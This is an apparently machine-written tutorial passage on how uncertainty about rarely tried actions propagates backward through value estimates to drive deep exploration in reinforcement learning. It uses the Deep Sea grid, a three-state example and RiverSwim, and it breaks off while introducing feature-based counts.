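# How uncertainty about rarely tried actions spreads backward through value estimates and drives multi-step exploration

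## Background: value estimates and why random exploration is slow

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act so as to collect reward. The agent isn't told which actions are correct and learns only from the data its own actions produce, so it has to explore. Exploration is harder when a reward is many steps away, because the agent has to take a long sequence of unusual actions before it finds out whether they lead to reward.

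One family of methods tracks how uncertain the agent is about each action and includes that uncertainty in the value estimates of earlier actions. An action that leads towards something unknown can then look worth taking even if the unknown is fifty steps away. The case for these methods is that simpler ones can fail badly, as a small grid problem called Deep Sea shows.

### States, actions and Q-values

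The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent takes an action in the environment's current state, receives a reward (a number, possibly negative), and moves to a next state. The probabilities of each reward and next state depend only on the current state and action. A state-action pair is a state and one action available in it, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Experience comes in episodes, each of which starts from an initial state and ends after a finite number of decisions, called the horizon, H. "Horizon" can also mean the number of decisions remaining.

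The Q-value of a state-action pair is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, define it by a relation between one step and the next:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + V(s′) ], where V(s′) is the largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′ in state s′

The value of taking action a in state s is the expected immediate reward r plus the value of the state s′ that follows, and the value of a state is the value of the best action in it. E is an average over chance, and V is zero after the last decision. Many papers, including *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026), also multiply V(s′) by a discount factor slightly below 1, so that distant rewards count for less. One can leave the factor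 out when episodes have a fixed length.

A Bellman update computes the right-hand side of the Bellman equation from current estimates and replaces the estimate on the left with the result. If the agent knew the environment completely, it could use value iteration, which sets all values to zero and then applies the update to every state-action pair H times. The first pass gives correct values for situations with one decision left, the second for two decisions left, and so on back to the start.

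An agent makes four moves in a row, with a penalty of 0.0025 for each and a reward of 1 on the last. The last move has a Q-value of 1 − 0.0025 = 0.9975. The move before it has a Q-value of 0.9975 − 0.0025 = 0.995, the second move 0.9925 and the first 0.99. After four passes of updates, the final reward largely determines the first move's value.

A learning agent does not know the probabilities, so it must work from what it observes. Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* gives the usual rule, Q-learning. After each step, the agent moves its old estimate a fraction of the way towards the observed reward plus the (discounted) estimated value of the next state. Because this target includes another estimate, an agent that has hardly tried the fourth move is still partly guessing at the value of the first, even if it has made that first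 move a thousand times.

### Two kinds of not knowing

That guesswork is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little data and shrinks as data arrive. Chance in the environment also makes outcomes uncertain, but more data does not remove it. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of an agent that chooses among coins with unknown biases. Before the first toss of a coin, the agent knows neither the coin's bias nor how the toss will land. After ten thousand tosses, it knows the bias almost exactly, but the next toss is as unpredictable as before.

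Only uncertainty about the coin's bias gives an agent a reason to explore. An agent that sought unpredictable outcomes for their own sake would keep tossing the fair coin forever. Uncertainty about a value is easy to confuse with randomness in outcomes, because the well-known "distributional" reinforcement learning methods also replace the single value estimate with a distribution. Osband and colleagues point out that this distribution describes how returns vary by chance. As data accumulate, a distribution over what the true value might be narrows to a point, but the distribution of returns does not.

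### The Deep Sea problem

Osband and colleagues designed Deep Sea to isolate the difficulty of distant rewards. The environment is an N by N grid, and every episode starts in the top left corner. Each decision moves the agent down one row, diagonally left or right. At the left edge, a left move goes straight down. An episode therefore lasts N decisions.

A chest in the bottom right corner holds either treasure or a bomb, with equal probability, and its content stays the same from episode to episode. Choosing "right" in that cell opens the chest, which gives a reward of +1 for treasure or −1 for a bomb. Each step right along the diagonal gives a reward of −0.01/N, and steps left give 0. The best policy is therefore to go right N times if the chest holds treasure, for a total reward of 0.99, and to go left if it holds a bomb, for a total of 0.

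The agent knows all of this except what the chest holds and which action moves it right in each cell. The two actions are numbered 1 and 2, and a separate coin flip for each cell has fixed which number means "right". One move from a cell reveals both labels there, since the agent sees where it lands and can infer what the other action does.

Only one sequence of actions opens the chest. A single step left takes the agent off the diagonal, and from there it cannot get back before the episode ends. An agent that picks its actions uniformly at random therefore opens the chest with probability 2^-N in any episode, and needs 2^N episodes on average. For N = 10 that is 1,024 episodes. For N = 50 it is about 1.1 quadrillion, which at a thousand episodes per second would take some 36,000 years. (The 2019 paper has "over a quintillion" at this point, a slip by a factor of about a thousand; Vashishtha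 (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, has the right figure of 10^15.)

Regret is the usual measure of how much reward an agent loses by learning slowly. For one episode, it is the expected reward of the best policy minus the expected reward of the policy the agent followed. Cumulative regret is the sum over all episodes. If the chest holds treasure, an agent that always goes left loses 0.99 per episode, or 9,900 over ten thousand episodes. An agent that needs fifty episodes to find the treasure loses about 50 in total. If the chest holds a bomb, opening it once adds 1.01 to regret. For any reasonable algorithm, cumulative regret divided by the number of episodes should fall towards zero, and the main question is how fast. When the environment is drawn at random, as with the chest, the average of regret over the possible environments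 is called Bayesian regret.

Many later experiments use a slightly different version of Deep Sea. In *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019) removed the bomb, so that there is always treasure, and applied the small penalty to every step right. They ran agents on grids from N = 10 to N = 50 for ten thousand episodes each, and counted a run as a success if its average regret fell below 0.9 in fewer than 2^N episodes. The penalties are tiny, but they are the only feedback an agent gets before it finds the treasure, and they discourage the steps right that it needs to take to get there.

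### Five ways to explore, and how long each takes

The fastest possible learner on Deep Sea goes right wherever it knows how and guesses elsewhere. In each episode, it follows the part of the diagonal it has already learned and learns which action goes right in at least one more cell. It needs about N episodes at worst and about half that on average. This rule works only on Deep Sea, so the relevant comparison is between general strategies.

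| Strategy | Expected episodes to learn | For N = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible learner | order N | about 25 |
| Pure exploitation | infinite | may never learn |
| Dithering | at least order 2^N | over 10^15 |
| Myopic exploration | infinite | may never learn |
| Optimism | order N | about 50 at most |
| Posterior sampling | order N | about 100 at most, on average |

Under **pure exploitation**, the agent does whatever has the highest value averaged over everything it considers possible. The chest is as likely to cost 1 as to pay 1, so its average value is zero. Getting there also costs money, so the agent stays away.

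The agent's expected time to open the chest is infinite. Osband and colleagues give this figure in their summary table, but their text incorrectly gives order 2^N episodes. In the first episode, the agent does not know which action is "left" in the starting cell, so it picks at random. If it goes right, it faces the same choice in the next cell. It must go right N times in a row to open the chest, which has probability 2^-N. If it goes left at any point, it does not reach the chest, but it has learned which action is "left" in the starting cell. Moving left has no penalty, while moving right has a penalty of 0.01/N and the chest's expected reward is zero, so the agent goes left from the starting cell in every later episode. It therefore never opens the chest with probability 1 − 2^-N. An expected time of 2^N would require a new chance of reaching the chest in every episode. Osband (2026),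 in *Delightful Exploration*, also describes the purely greedy policy as never finding the reward. Never opening the chest loses reward only when it holds treasure, because going left is the best policy when it holds a bomb.

**Myopic exploration** does value information, but only what the very next step will reveal. This is a sound idea in bandit problems, where an action has no consequences beyond its immediate reward. In Deep Sea it ends up where pure exploitation does. Once the agent knows the labels of the starting cell, a step right reveals nothing new there and costs a little, so the agent steps left. It may then spend many episodes learning the labels of cells on the left of the grid, which are free to explore and useless. Here too the text of the 2019 paper has order 2^N and the table infinity, and the same argument decides for the table. (Usage varies. Dann, Mansour and colleagues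 (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, apply the word "myopic" to dithering.)

**Dithering** adds randomness to the choices a pure exploiter would make. The most common form is epsilon-greedy, in which the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value with probability 1 − ε and a uniformly random action otherwise. In Boltzmann exploration, actions with higher estimates are exponentially more likely, and a temperature parameter sets how much more. Both methods give the agent a new chance in every episode, but because the estimates favour left, neither ever chooses right with probability above one half. The chance of choosing right N times in a row is therefore at most 2^-N, regardless of how ε or the temperature is set.

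Ordinary settings of ε do much worse than that. With ε = 0.1, the agent has a 0.05 probability of stepping right from a cell whose labels it knows. On a grid of only ten rows, with all labels along the diagonal known, it opens the chest about once in ten trillion episodes. Dithering is slow partly because it keeps trying actions that the data have already shown to be bad. The larger problem on Deep Sea is that each random step is independent of the one before, so nothing keeps the agent moving right once it has started.

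**Optimism** means acting on a plausible high estimate of each value instead of the average. Until the agent opens the chest, treasure is plausible, so the agent computes its Q-values as if treasure were there. The Bellman updates carry the supposed +1 back up the diagonal, as in the four-move example, and at the starting cell the estimated value of "right" is nearly 1, compared with 0 for "left". In every episode, the agent then walks to the edge of what it knows and learns the labels of another cell, so it reaches the chest in about N episodes. If it finds a bomb, it goes left from then on.

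**Posterior sampling** replaces the high estimate with a random one. Before each episode, the agent draws one possibility from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. Until it has opened the chest, half of these draws contain treasure, and in those episodes it behaves like the optimist. In the other half, it goes left and makes no progress. It therefore needs 2N episodes on average, about twice as many as the optimist. Osband and colleagues still prefer it because in large problems a good optimistic estimate often takes too much computation, while an approximate random draw may not.

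Optimism and posterior sampling succeed because both make the agent accept lower rewards for several steps in a row to learn something at the end. This is deep exploration, in which the agent chooses actions for what they will let it learn later, not only for what they reveal immediately.

### Why dithering persists

Deep Sea is designed to be a worst case, with only one rewarding sequence of actions and misleading penalties along it. Dann and colleagues observe that epsilon-greedy and similar methods fail on some tasks but do well on many others. They define a quantity α, the myopic exploration gap, which depends on the environment, the exploration policy and the class of value functions, and prove that the amount of data needed grows as 1/α². Random actions are good enough when the dynamics and rewards make α large.

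Osband reports that large-scale systems default to epsilon-greedy when the problem is too big to explore fully, because it is simple, needs no representation of uncertainty, and interferes with the normal policy only a fraction ε of the time. Diaz-Bone and colleagues agree that practical deep reinforcement learning still relies largely on independent random perturbations of single actions, but warn that finding reward this way may take time exponential in the horizon. The case against dithering is therefore very strong where success needs a long unbroken sequence of actions, but weak where rewards are frequent or random behaviour happens to find them.

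### Where the idea came from

The idea that an incentive to explore should spread backward predates deep learning. Around 1990 Sutton added an exploration bonus to Q-learning, extra reward that grew with the square root of the time since the agent had last tried a given action in a given state. The agent also practiced on a learned model of its environment, and the updates from this practice passed the bonus back to earlier states. In one test, three agents learned a long route through a maze, and a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps. Only the agent with the bonus found the shortcut, though its exploration had slightly lowered its rate of reward before the maze changed.

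Meuleau and Bourgine (1999) named both halves of the method in the subtitle of *Exploration of Multi-State Environments*: "Local Measures and Back-Propagation of Uncertainty". According to Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, all earlier results for general Markov decision processes were asymptotic. These results guaranteed good behaviour in the limit, provided the agent visited every state infinitely often, but did not bound how long that would take.

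Their own algorithm divides states into known and unknown. A state becomes known once the agent has tried every action there often enough for its estimates to be accurate. The central lemma is that, for any small margin α, either some policy that stays among the known states comes within α of the best achievable return over the next T steps, or some policy leaves the known states within T steps with probability greater than α/G. Here G is the largest possible T-step return.

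The agent can compute both policies. It computes the second using a copy of its model in which a single state represents all unknown states and gives the maximum reward, while known states give none. Value iteration on this copy finds the route most likely to reach an unknown state, however many steps that takes. Each trip adds data about an unknown state, and the number of states is finite, so the total effort grows only polynomially with the number of states and the horizon. Osband and colleagues credit Kearns and Singh with showing that learning in polynomial time requires exploration planned over several steps.

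Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-MAX*, merged the two computations into one. Their agent starts with an optimistic model in which every action in every state gives the maximum reward, corrects the model from observations, and always follows the model's optimal policy. Hans and Udluft (2010), in *Uncertainty Propagation for Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, instead computed an uncertainty for each Q-value and used both to steer the agent towards promising states it had not explored enough. The randomized value functions of the 2019 paper belong to the same line of work, as does RLSVI, the algorithm that produces them by fitting values to data with added noise.

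## The mechanism worked by hand: from one little-known action to the first decision

Osband and colleagues use an environment with four states, numbered 1 to 4, and two actions, "up" and "down", to explain how RLSVI leads to deep exploration. The agent has tried "down" in state 4, written (4, down), only once. It has tried every other state-action pair so often that it knows the average reward and the transition probabilities nearly exactly. Its uncertainty about (4, down) can change what it does in state 1, several moves earlier.

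### From the last decision back to the first

With one decision left, a Q-value is just an expected immediate reward, so the agent is unsure only about (4, down). With two decisions left, it is also unsure about (4, up) and (3, down), because both can lead to state 4, where "down" is available. It is less unsure about these than about (4, down), because there is a reasonable chance that the move ends in another state. With three decisions left, the agent also becomes unsure about pairs that can lead to state 3. With enough decisions left, the uncertainty reaches state 1.

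The agent has enough data on (3, down) that its local uncertainty, meaning what it doesn't know about the pair's immediate reward and next state, is practically zero. But its propagated uncertainty, which also includes what it doesn't know about later steps on the path, is not negligible. An agent that considered only local uncertainty would find nothing worth exploring in state 3.

RLSVI reproduces this pattern without computing any variances. Before an episode, it adds a random number z to each reward in its stored data, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v. It then calculates values from the altered data, starting with one decision left. If the agent keeps a separate value for every state-action pair and puts no weight on prior beliefs, each pass is an average:

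Q̃ₕ₊₁(s, a) = average, over all recorded tries of (s, a), of [ r + z + max Q̃ₕ(s′, a′) ]

The tilde marks a sampled value, h is the number of decisions left, and the maximum is over the actions a′ in the next state s′.

Suppose v is 1 and the agent has 10,000 recorded tries of (3, down). The 10,000 values of z nearly cancel when averaged, leaving noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. There is only one z at (4, down), so the noise in that pair's value has a standard deviation of 1. If half the recorded moves from (3, down) ended in state 4, and "down" has the higher sampled value there, half of the z from (4, down) also enters the value of (3, down). This inherited noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, fifty times that of the noise from (3, down)'s own tries.

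In some episodes z is high, which raises the sampled values along the way to (4, down), so the agent goes there. This works well only if RLSVI keeps the same z in every pass. The value of a first move averages over many ways of reaching (4, down), some with more decisions left than others. If there are four equally likely arrival times, the noise in that average has a standard deviation of 1 with a shared z, but only 0.5 with a fresh z for each pass, because high and low draws partly cancel. Osband and colleagues warn that this averaging makes the first move less likely to ever look good.

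### A path of three states

A smaller example lets us follow every number. It has three states, A, B and C, in that order, and the agent starts in A. In each state it can "stop", which is worth 0 and ends the episode. In A and B it can also go "on", which gives a reward of -0.1 and always leads to the next state. In C the other action is "try". The agent has tried it once and believes its value is Z, a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It knows everything else.

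A posterior-sampling agent draws one value of Z before the episode and computes backward from C. Three draws show what can happen.

| Drawn Z | Value of state C | Q-value of "on" in B | Q-value of "on" in A | Choice in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.10 | on |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.05 | stop |
| −0.80 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 | stop |

In the last row, C is worth 0 rather than −0.80 because the agent could stop there. In the middle row, "try" looks good enough to justify the move from B but not the move from A as well. Written as one formula, the sampled value of the first move is

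Q(A, on) = −0.1 + max(0, −0.1 + max(0, Z))

which is positive exactly when Z is above 0.2. A standard normal variable exceeds 0.2 with probability 0.42, so the agent sets out in about 42% of episodes and first gets to C after 2.4 episodes on average. An agent that drew a new Z in every state could turn back halfway. This one keeps its draw, so it always reaches C once it has set out, and always takes "try" there.

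An agent that replaces Z with its mean, 0, values state C at 0 and "on" at −0.1 in both A and B. It therefore never chooses "on", just as a purely exploiting agent never seeks the chest in Deep Sea.

Epsilon-greedy starts from the same estimates. With ε = 0.1, it goes on from A with probability 0.05 and from B with probability 0.05, so it reaches C in one of every 400 episodes on average. There it takes "try" only half the time, because "try" and "stop" are tied at 0.

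The gap between the two agents widens quickly on longer paths. If every extra move also carries a penalty of 0.1, the sampling agent needs a Z larger than the total penalty, while epsilon-greedy needs another random choice of the right action for each move.

| Moves to the uncertain action | Z must exceed | Sampling agent arrives | Epsilon-greedy arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 42% of episodes | 1 episode in 400 |
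| 5 | 0.5 | 31% | 1 in 3.2 million |
| 10 | 1.0 | 16% | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 20 | 2.0 | 2.3% | 1 in 10²⁶ |

The sampling agent becomes less likely to set out only because the total penalty along the way grows. If twenty moves carried a total penalty of 0.2, it would still set out in 42% of episodes. This is why posterior sampling has so little trouble with the long diagonal in Deep Sea, where the penalties are tiny.

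### How the maximum turns variance into optimism

The sampled value of state C is positive on average, even though the estimate for "try" is 0 and the agent has no reason to think the true value is higher. Half the draws of Z are negative, and the maximum replaces them with 0. The other half average about 0.80, so the mean of max(0, Z) is about 0.40.

The penalties along the way reduce this figure but don't cancel it. The sampled value of "on" in A averages 0.25, against −0.1 for the agent that uses the mean. The sampled values are no longer normally distributed. In 54% of draws, Z is at most 0.1 and the value is exactly −0.1, while the remaining draws form a tail above that. Osband and colleagues make the same observation about RLSVI, where each fit to noisy data gives a normally distributed result, but the final values are not normal because every pass takes a maximum over actions.

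For a normal Z with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the general formula is

E[max(0, Z)] = μ Φ(μ/σ) + σ φ(μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ the area under it to the left of a point. When μ is 0, the result is 0.40σ, so twice the uncertainty gives twice the optimism. When σ is 1 and μ is −1, the result is only 0.08, and at μ = −2 it is below 0.01. An action that the data have shown to be clearly worse than stopping adds almost nothing, even though its exact value remains uncertain.

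The optimism is wrong as a forecast for the coming episode. A trip to C reduces the return by 0.2 and "try" is worth 0 on average, so the agent should expect to lose 0.2, but it gains information for later episodes. Suppose one more try would reveal the value of Z exactly. From then on, the agent would collect Z − 0.2 per episode if Z is above 0.2 and otherwise stop in A, for an average of 0.31 per episode. One later episode is therefore enough, on average, to make up for the loss, and a hundred later episodes leave an average net gain of about 30.5. If no episodes follow, the trip is a mistake, but neither the sampled value nor the maximum depends on the number of remaining episodes.

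Taking the maximum can also produce too much optimism. With two independent actions of this kind, the larger draw averages 0.56, and with ten, the largest averages 1.54. A state can therefore look attractive just because it offers many little-known actions.

Osband, Van Roy and Wen (2014) formalize this argument in *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*. They call a random quantity X "stochastically optimistic" for another, Y, if the average of u(X) is at least as large as the average of u(Y) for every function u that is increasing and convex (its slope never falls). The function max(0, x − 0.2), from the three-state example, is one such function. A normal variable with mean 0 is stochastically optimistic for the constant 0, even though both have the same average. Taking the best action and averaging over next states both preserve this relation, so a proof can work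 backward from the last decision to the first. With enough added noise, and under assumptions about the prior, the sampled Q-values are then stochastically optimistic for the true ones at every step.

### How the incentive fades

If the results of "try" have a standard deviation of 1, the estimate of their average after n tries has a standard deviation of 1/√n. An optimistic agent that adds 1/√n to its estimate sets out as long as the sum exceeds the cost of 0.2. If the estimate happens to stay at 0, the agent stops setting out after 25 tries.

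| Tries so far (n) | Standard deviation | Optimist's Q-value of "on" in A | Sampling agent sets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 42% of episodes |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 34% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 21% |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0 | 16% |
| 100 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 2.3% |

By then, the optimistic agent has made 24 trips, which have lowered its total reward by 4.8. The sampling agent has no such cut-off, but it makes the trip less and less often. After 225 tries, it does so about once in 740 episodes.

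In practice the estimate changes as results come in. If the estimate μ is below 0.2, the value needed to make the trip worthwhile, the optimistic agent stops when n reaches 1/(0.2 − μ)². If μ stays at −0.5, the agent stops after three tries. If it stays at 0.1, the agent continues until n = 100. The agent therefore explores close calls the most, which is sensible because they take the most data to settle. If the estimate settles above 0.2, the agent keeps making the trip for the reward itself.

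Adding exactly one standard deviation can make the agent abandon a good action after one unlucky result. If the true average of "try" is 0.5, the trip is well worth making, but the first result will still be below −0.8 about 10% of the time. With a first result of −0.9, the optimistic value is 0.1, so the agent stops in A, never returns, and gets no more data that could correct the error. After the same result, the sampling agent still draws a Z above 0.2 in about 14% of episodes, so it usually goes back within a few more. An optimistic agent can reduce this risk by adding more than one standard deviation, but it will then make more wasted trips when the action really is bad.

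### What chance and distance do to the uncertainty

So far, every move along the way has succeeded with certainty. Suppose instead that an action leads to the uncertain pair with a known probability p, and otherwise to a state whose value K the agent knows. Suppose also that the policy is fixed, so that the agent will take the uncertain action whenever it gets the chance. Writing X for the unknown value, r for the known average reward and γ for the discount factor, the Q-value of the earlier action is

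Q = r + γ [ pX + (1 − p)K ]

Only X is unknown here. The reward r and the value K shift the result without affecting its spread, so the standard deviation of Q is γp times the standard deviation of X. With p = 0.5 and no discounting, half of X's standard deviation remains one step earlier, and a quarter remains two steps earlier if both moves have the same odds.

Hans and Udluft obtain the same factor from the standard rule for propagating measurement errors, which multiplies the error in an input by the derivative of the output with respect to that input. The derivative of the Bellman update with respect to the next state's value is γp. Their update also has terms for errors in the estimated rewards and transition probabilities, but these vanish at state-action pairs the agent knows well.

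Penalties along the way do not affect the factor. In the three-state example, an agent committed to "on, on, try" has a Q-value in A with a mean of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, the same as at C. The rule is exact only for a fixed policy, because when the agent is free to stop, the maximum cuts off the bad outcomes and lowers the standard deviation of "on" in A to 0.55.

Distance reduces the uncertainty that reaches the first decision only through γ and p. If every step succeeds, about 60% of the standard deviation remains after fifty steps with γ = 0.99, but only 8% with γ = 0.95. Much of it can also remain when moves sometimes fail. The 2014 paper by Osband and colleagues describes a chain of N states in which a move right succeeds with probability 1 − 1/N and otherwise takes the agent left. The only reward is at the right end, and the episode is just long enough to reach it if every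 move succeeds. For N = 50, the probability that all 49 moves succeed is 0.98⁴⁹, or about 0.37. If the agent is unsure only about the size of the reward, 37% of the standard deviation remains at the first decision.

Several routes can lead to the same unknown, which affects how their uncertainties combine. If an action can lead to two places whose values depend on the same unknown in the same way, their standard deviations add, each weighted by its probability. If the values depend on independent unknowns, their variances add instead, and the total is smaller. Hans and Udluft tested what happens when an agent ignores this difference. In their test problem, RiverSwim, an agent in a row of six states swims against a current towards a very large reward at the right end, with a small reward available at the left. In the middle states, swimming right moves the agent right with probability 0.3,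 leaves it in place with probability 0.6 and moves it back with probability 0.1.

Because the agent so often stays in place, the uncertainty about a state's value depends on itself. Leaving out the small chance of drifting back, and using their γ of 0.95, the correct calculation for a standard deviation σ is

σ = 0.95 (0.6σ + 0.3σ′), which gives σ = 0.66σ′

where σ′ is the standard deviation one state to the right. An agent that treats the two contributions as independent adds squares:

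σ² = 0.95² (0.36σ² + 0.09σ′²), which gives σ = 0.35σ′

Over the four middle states, the correct version retains 19% of the uncertainty, and the simplified version, which ignores correlations, retains 1.4%. This is consistent with Hans and Udluft's results, in which the agent that tracked correlations collected a total reward of 2.59 million over 5,000 steps and the simplified agent collected 0.62 million. The simplified agent remained very uncertain about the last state throughout, but too little of this uncertainty reached the states on the left, so it kept collecting the small reward there unless it found the large one early.

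Tracking correlations took seven minutes of computing time, compared with 14 seconds for the simplified version. In a maze where fewer actions lead to the same next states, ignoring correlations did no harm (a total reward of 554, against 521 with them). A third version also ignored correlations, but added the uncertainty directly to the Q-values in every pass, as an exploration bonus does. It collected 3.16 million in RiverSwim and took 14 seconds. (The uncertainty Bellman equation of O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2018), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, errs on the other side, since it multiplies the variance by p and so the standard deviation by the larger factor √p.)

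### When the first decision changes

Uncertainty about a later action, however large, can't affect the first decision if the estimated p is zero at any step of the only path to that action. An agent that estimates p by simple counting can get a zero by chance. If a move succeeds one time in ten, for example, ten tries will all fail with probability 35%. Hans and Udluft avoid zero estimates by starting the count for each possible next state at a small number of imaginary visits. With 0.3 visits per state, the number they used in RiverSwim, and six possible next states, ten failures leave an estimate of 0.3/11.8, or 2.5%.

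Actions that the agent has never tried need similar treatment. Sutton gave his agent a starting model in which every untried action produced no reward and left the state unchanged. The model was wrong, but it gave each untried action an entry, so updates could pass that action's exploration bonus back. Agents without a bonus had no such help when a shortcut opened in the maze. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a textbook chapter, points out that because their models contained no shortcut, the more these agents planned, the less likely they were to step towards it. Diaz-Bone and colleagues say an exploring agent should estimate "reachable novelty", and warn that even a good local measure of uncertainty is not enough if the agent cannot pass it reliably through time.

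The agent must also carry out the updates, and each pass moves information back only one step. In the three-state example, a Q-learning agent that updates only the action it has just taken must go "on" from B again before the uncertainty about "try" can affect B, and then "on" from A before it can affect A. If it already prefers to stop in A, it makes neither update. Replaying stored experience or practicing on a learned model solves this, because the agent can update B and A without visiting them.

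The textbook chapter shows the difference in speed on a maze with 47 states and a single reward at the goal. An agent that learned only from its actual moves needed about 25 episodes to perform close to optimally. With five practice updates after each move it needed about five episodes, and with fifty it needed three. After the first episode, only the last step before the goal had a positive value, so most randomly chosen practice updates changed nothing. Working backward from states whose values have just changed avoids many of these wasted updates. The experiment measured how a known reward spreads, but an exploration bonus or a sampled value spreads through the same updates.

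Finally, the possible gain must exceed the cost of the way. For an optimist who adds κ standard deviations, and leaving discounting aside, the condition is

p (μ + κσ) > c

where μ and σ describe the belief about the uncertain action, p is the probability of reaching it and c is the total cost of the trip. Suppose "on" in B now leads to C only with probability p and otherwise ends the episode with nothing. At p = 0.5, the sampling agent needs a Z above 0.4 and sets out in 34% of episodes. At p = 0.1 it needs a Z above 2, so it sets out in 2.3% of episodes and reaches C in about 0.2%. The agent that adds one standard deviation does not set out even once at p = 0.1, because a tenth of 1 is less than 0.2.

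A good alternative raises the threshold for exploring, just as a penalty does. If "stop" in A gave a reward of 0.5 instead of 0, the original sampling agent would need to draw a Z above 0.7, so it would set out in 24% of episodes instead of 42%.

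## First step: measuring what is unknown about a single action

In the three-state example, the uncertainty about "try" was simply a given number, a standard deviation of 1. A real agent has to work out such a number from its own records, for every state-action pair, before it can pass anything backward. O'Donoghue and colleagues define the local uncertainty of a pair as a variance with one part for the reward and one for the next state:

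ν(s, a) = Var(μ) + Qmax² · Σ Var(P(s′)) / E(P(s′))

Here μ is the unknown average reward, P(s′) is the unknown probability of moving to state s′, and Qmax is the largest size a Q-value can have. Var and E are the variance and mean under the agent's current beliefs, and the sum runs over all next states the state-action pair can lead to.

### Counting tries in a table

Suppose the rewards from one pair have variance σr². The sum of n independent rewards has variance nσr². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves σr²/n.

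A prior belief adds a little to the count. If the agent starts with a normal belief of variance λ and assumes that single observations vary with variance v, Osband and colleagues give the remaining variance after n tries as

v / (n + k), where k = v/λ

The prior has the same weight as k imaginary tries. With v = 1 and λ = 100, k is 0.01, so one real observation far outweighs the prior.

For the next state, the usual choice is a Dirichlet distribution, which represents beliefs about the probabilities of several outcomes. Its starting counts play the part of Hans and Udluft's imaginary visits, and each real visit adds 1. If the counts total N and one next state has a share p of them, the believed probability of that state has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/(N + 1). Dividing by the mean, as the definition of ν requires, leaves (1 − p)/(N + 1). The shares add up to 1, so the sum over |S| next states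 is (|S| − 1)/(N + 1), which is less than |S|/n. The two parts together give the bound of O'Donoghue and colleagues:

ν(s, a) ≤ (σr² + Qmax² |S|) / n

In this example, an episode has ten decisions with average rewards between −1 and 1, so Qmax is 10. Individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and the action can lead to two states.

| Tries (n) | Reward part | Transition part | Bound on the standard deviation |
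|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 200 | 14.2 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 2 | 1.42 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

The first row is useless as an estimate, since a quantity between −10 and 10 can't have a standard deviation above 10. The bound is loose because it allows the values of the next states to differ as much as possible. Suppose the agent knows that the two states are worth 3 and 5, started both counts at 1, and has landed in each state half the time over 100 tries. Its doubt about the transition probabilities then adds a variance of only 1/103, and the total standard deviation is 0.14 instead of 1.42. In practice, O'Donoghue and colleagues keep the 1/n, which is the reliable part, and replace the constant with β², which the designer tunes.

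Counting can also reduce uncertainty too slowly. A Dirichlet belief allows for random transitions, so an agent that has seen a move succeed once still expects it to fail sometimes. In Deep Sea, every move is deterministic, so one try is enough to learn what it does. Osband and colleagues ran two rival algorithms there, PSRL and UCRL2, and updated both as if each observed transition had occurred ten times.

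Visits can be counted separately for each step of the episode or pooled across steps. O'Donoghue and colleagues count them separately because their proof assumes that the agent never returns to a state within an episode. If the environment behaves the same way at every step, pooling is valid and can give up to H times as much data per state-action pair.

### Why chance must stay out of the measure

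The variance of single rewards, σr², is pure chance, but it belongs in the formula because noisier rewards take more tries to average out. The agent must divide it by n so that its contribution shrinks with each try. An agent that uses its prediction error as its measure of uncertainty leaves out that division. If it predicts the next reward with the average of n earlier ones, its expected squared error is σr² (1 + 1/n), which never falls below σr².

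Suppose an agent has tried one action 10,000 times and another only once. The first action's rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and the second's have a standard deviation of 0.1. Expected squared error is 1.0001 for the first action and 0.02 for the second, so an agent that seeks out errors prefers the first, where the error is about 50 times larger. But the variance due to ignorance is 0.0001 for the first action and 0.01 for the second, which is 100 times larger.

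The resulting failure is usually called the noisy-TV problem. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) describes an agent that gets stuck watching a screen of static, which may already be running or which the agent may turn on by pressing a button on a remote control. Counting what the agent sees doesn't help, because every random picture is new and has a count of zero. The count of button presses does rise, but if the pictures are also states, each with its own untried actions, Bellman updates carry this error in the local measure back to the button and to every action that leads there, just as they would carry real uncertainty.

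Hou and colleagues reward the agent for the drop in prediction error between one version of its model and the next. Static produces no lasting drop because training can't make it predictable. Assuming normally distributed noise, they prove that the reward is zero when the agent has learned nothing and otherwise at least proportional to the information gained. In their tests, agents given this reward visited more states in a 3D maze and scored higher in Atari games than agents given rival bonuses. But the reward measures what the agent has just learned, and an agent deciding whether to make a long trip needs an estimate of what is still unknown at the end of it.

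### Borrowing counts from similar states

In a large environment, an agent rarely sees the same state twice, so a table of counts contains almost only zeros and ones. One remedy is to describe each state by a feature vector φ of d numbers and estimate an action's value as a weighted sum of these features. The agent fits the weights by least squares to its recorded tries of that action.

Let Φ be the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors of those tries. If the targets vary independently with variance 1, the fitted weights have variance (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹, and the estimated value of a state with features φ has variance

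1/n̂ = φᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ

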